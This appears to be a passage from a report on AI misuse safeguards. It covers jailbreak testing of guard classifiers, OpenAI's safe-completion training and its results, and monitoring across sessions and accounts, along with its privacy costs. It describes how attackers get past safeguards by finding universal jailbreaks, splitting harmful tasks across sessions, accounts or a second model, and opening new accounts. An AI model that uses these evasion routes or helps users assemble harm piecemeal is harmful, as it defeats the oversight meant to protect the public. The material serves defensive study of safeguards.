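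The researchers report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most questions in a subject. The vulnerability that testers found worked on at least six of the eight, so it may count as universal under that definition. Testers in the paid programme had also found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

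All these results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where dangerous answers tend to contain specific technical details. Judging the answer may not work as well for influence operations or stalking, because a persuasive article or a list of someone's public appearances can look the same whether or not the user means harm.

### Training a model to limit what it reveals

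A separate classifier can only allow or block an answer. Safe-completions, a training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, instead trains the main model to leave out the dangerous parts and give the rest. The method builds on deliberative alignment, which trained models to choose between answering and refusing. Yuan and colleagues added a third option, which is to give general information without details that someone could act on.

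During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how safe the answer is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The scores below are made up for a request that could have either a legitimate or a harmful use.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General explanation with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
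| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The full answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and the bare refusal gets little because it isn't helpful. The model gets the most reward by being as helpful as the rules permit. Training also penalizes minor violations less than severe ones, which should make the model's remaining mistakes less dangerous.

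OpenAI changed its written policy to match. The old policy was based on whether a user seemed to want instructions for wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act meaningfully easier, so the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but not explain how to carry them out. Intent still matters when it is obvious. If a user states a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give other users.

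#### Results on dual-use requests

Yuan and colleagues compared the new training with refusal training by using each method on one of two otherwise matching experimental models. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which shows how the released products differ but can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, which a language model sorted into benign, dual-use and malicious.

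In the matched experiment, which changed only the safety training, judging the answer instead of the user's intent made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on other prompts about the same. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal acts, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor. Between o3 and GPT-5, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. This is weaker evidence for judging answers over intent, because the two models differ in more than their safety training.

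Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Only safe answers received a helpfulness score, so this increase doesn't mean that the model helped with more harmful plans. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain probably came from more informative refusals.

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the matched experiment on these prompts, the new method was about as safe as refusal training and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

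People who judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy mostly agreed with these findings. In the matched experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, the prompts came from ordinary use, so the study measured how models handle unclear requests, not how they respond to an attacker who adapts.

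#### Later evaluations

OpenAI still uses safe completion as a measure for newer models. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.970 on dual-use biology requests, up from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested both models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from Sol's 99%.

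SecureBio's test also shows why safe completions are hard to measure. SecureBio counts an answer as a refusal if it doesn't substantively address the request. A partial answer that leaves out everything dangerous could count against the model, even though the training aims to produce such answers. SecureBio had noted when it tested Sol that the answers it didn't count as refusals varied a lot in risk.

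Safe-completion training alone probably doesn't make a model resistant to jailbreaks. On a fixed set of attacks seeking high-risk biology help, GPT-5.5 resisted 11.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI had designed the attacks to defeat its earlier models, so the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerate how weak they are. But both models came after GPT-5 and still gave unsafe help when attacked. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to training against attacks.

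### When harm is divided among sessions

An exchange classifier can judge an answer in the context of one conversation, but a user can collect safe answers from several conversations and combine them elsewhere. TurnGate, for example, looks for the answer that would complete something harmful, but it can't identify that answer if the earlier pieces are in another session. Testers exposed a similar weakness by dividing cyberattack tasks among permitted requests to Fable 5.1.

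In its cybersecurity planning for Astra, OpenAI recognises that steps that are each permitted can become harmful when someone combines them across sessions, accounts and products. The review by Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

Defenders may benefit when an attack takes a long time. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes OpenAI's finding that creating a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained use of an AI system. OpenAI therefore looks for prolonged patterns of misuse as well as individual dangerous answers. One mistake by the guardrail matters less if the attacker needs many more answers and each new request gives the monitor another chance to detect the misuse.

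#### What a developer can link

ChatGPT can carry some safety information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

In difficult tests spread over several conversations, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining failure rates are unknown. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so errors in them could affect how ChatGPT later treats a user. In May 2026, the system covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might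 later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

For those two subjects, OpenAI monitors accounts. If an account reaches a set level of risk, an automated system, and sometimes a person, examines it more closely. Repeated attempts to build a cyberattack from smaller steps can count against an account even if no single attempt would. OpenAI may then add monitoring, restrict what the model will answer, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or close the account. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool", because legitimate security work can look much the same.

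Linking requests to one person is harder when people use a model through another company's app. OpenAI may know which company sent a request but not which of its customers wrote it. In its guide for developers, OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that apps attach a scrambled identifier for each user. The identifier doesn't carry over between sessions or OpenAI services unless the app sends the same one each time. Without an identifier, OpenAI may have to restrict the whole app to stop one person.

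#### The cost in privacy

A monitor that connects conversations needs a record of them, and checking the conversations it flags may require people to read private messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff review flagged conversations along with the user's earlier behaviour. The company may contact the police if it finds a credible and imminent threat to others.

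Attackers are rare, so most of the people whose messages staff read may be innocent, even if the monitor seldom flags innocent users. An automated second check could reduce how many conversations staff read, but it would still have to process the users' messages.

Many businesses also have legal or contractual reasons not to let an AI company store their data. OpenAI offers some of them zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. The existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, so they can't detect a pattern across several.

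OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a possible solution called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the conversations on its own systems, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026, and the preview does not include detection or false alarm rates.

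This design protects privacy but makes an alarm harder to verify, because OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation that triggered it. A wrongly flagged customer can choose to share the evidence, but one who is misusing the model has no reason to, so OpenAI may have to decide whether to act based on the automated result alone.

Anthropic initially chose to keep more data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it introduced 30-day retention for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. It planned to phase in the system from autumn 2026.

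#### New accounts and other providers

Account-level monitoring works only while the attacker uses accounts that the developer can connect. If the attacker sends each message from a new account, the monitor has only weak evidence about each account, even if it links every session within an account.

Model developers can make it harder for banned users to return with another account. OpenAI bans other accounts that it connects to the same user and tries to detect new ones. When people use a model through an app, keeping banned users out depends partly on the app's developer. OpenAI warns that blocking an identifier works only if the app prevents the blocked person from opening another account.

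Verified access is a partial answer. The developer can limit the most sensitive details by default and provide more to people who prove their identity and their need for them. An attacker with a new anonymous account then gains little beyond the default. But attackers can steal verified accounts, and honest researchers without a recognised institution may struggle to qualify.

None of this lets one company monitor what a user does with another company's model. In the Fable 5.1 tests, the four working attacks relied on a second model for critical steps. If different companies had run the two models, neither company would have had the full record. An attacker can also run a downloadable model on their own computer, where no provider can monitor the conversation or cut off access.
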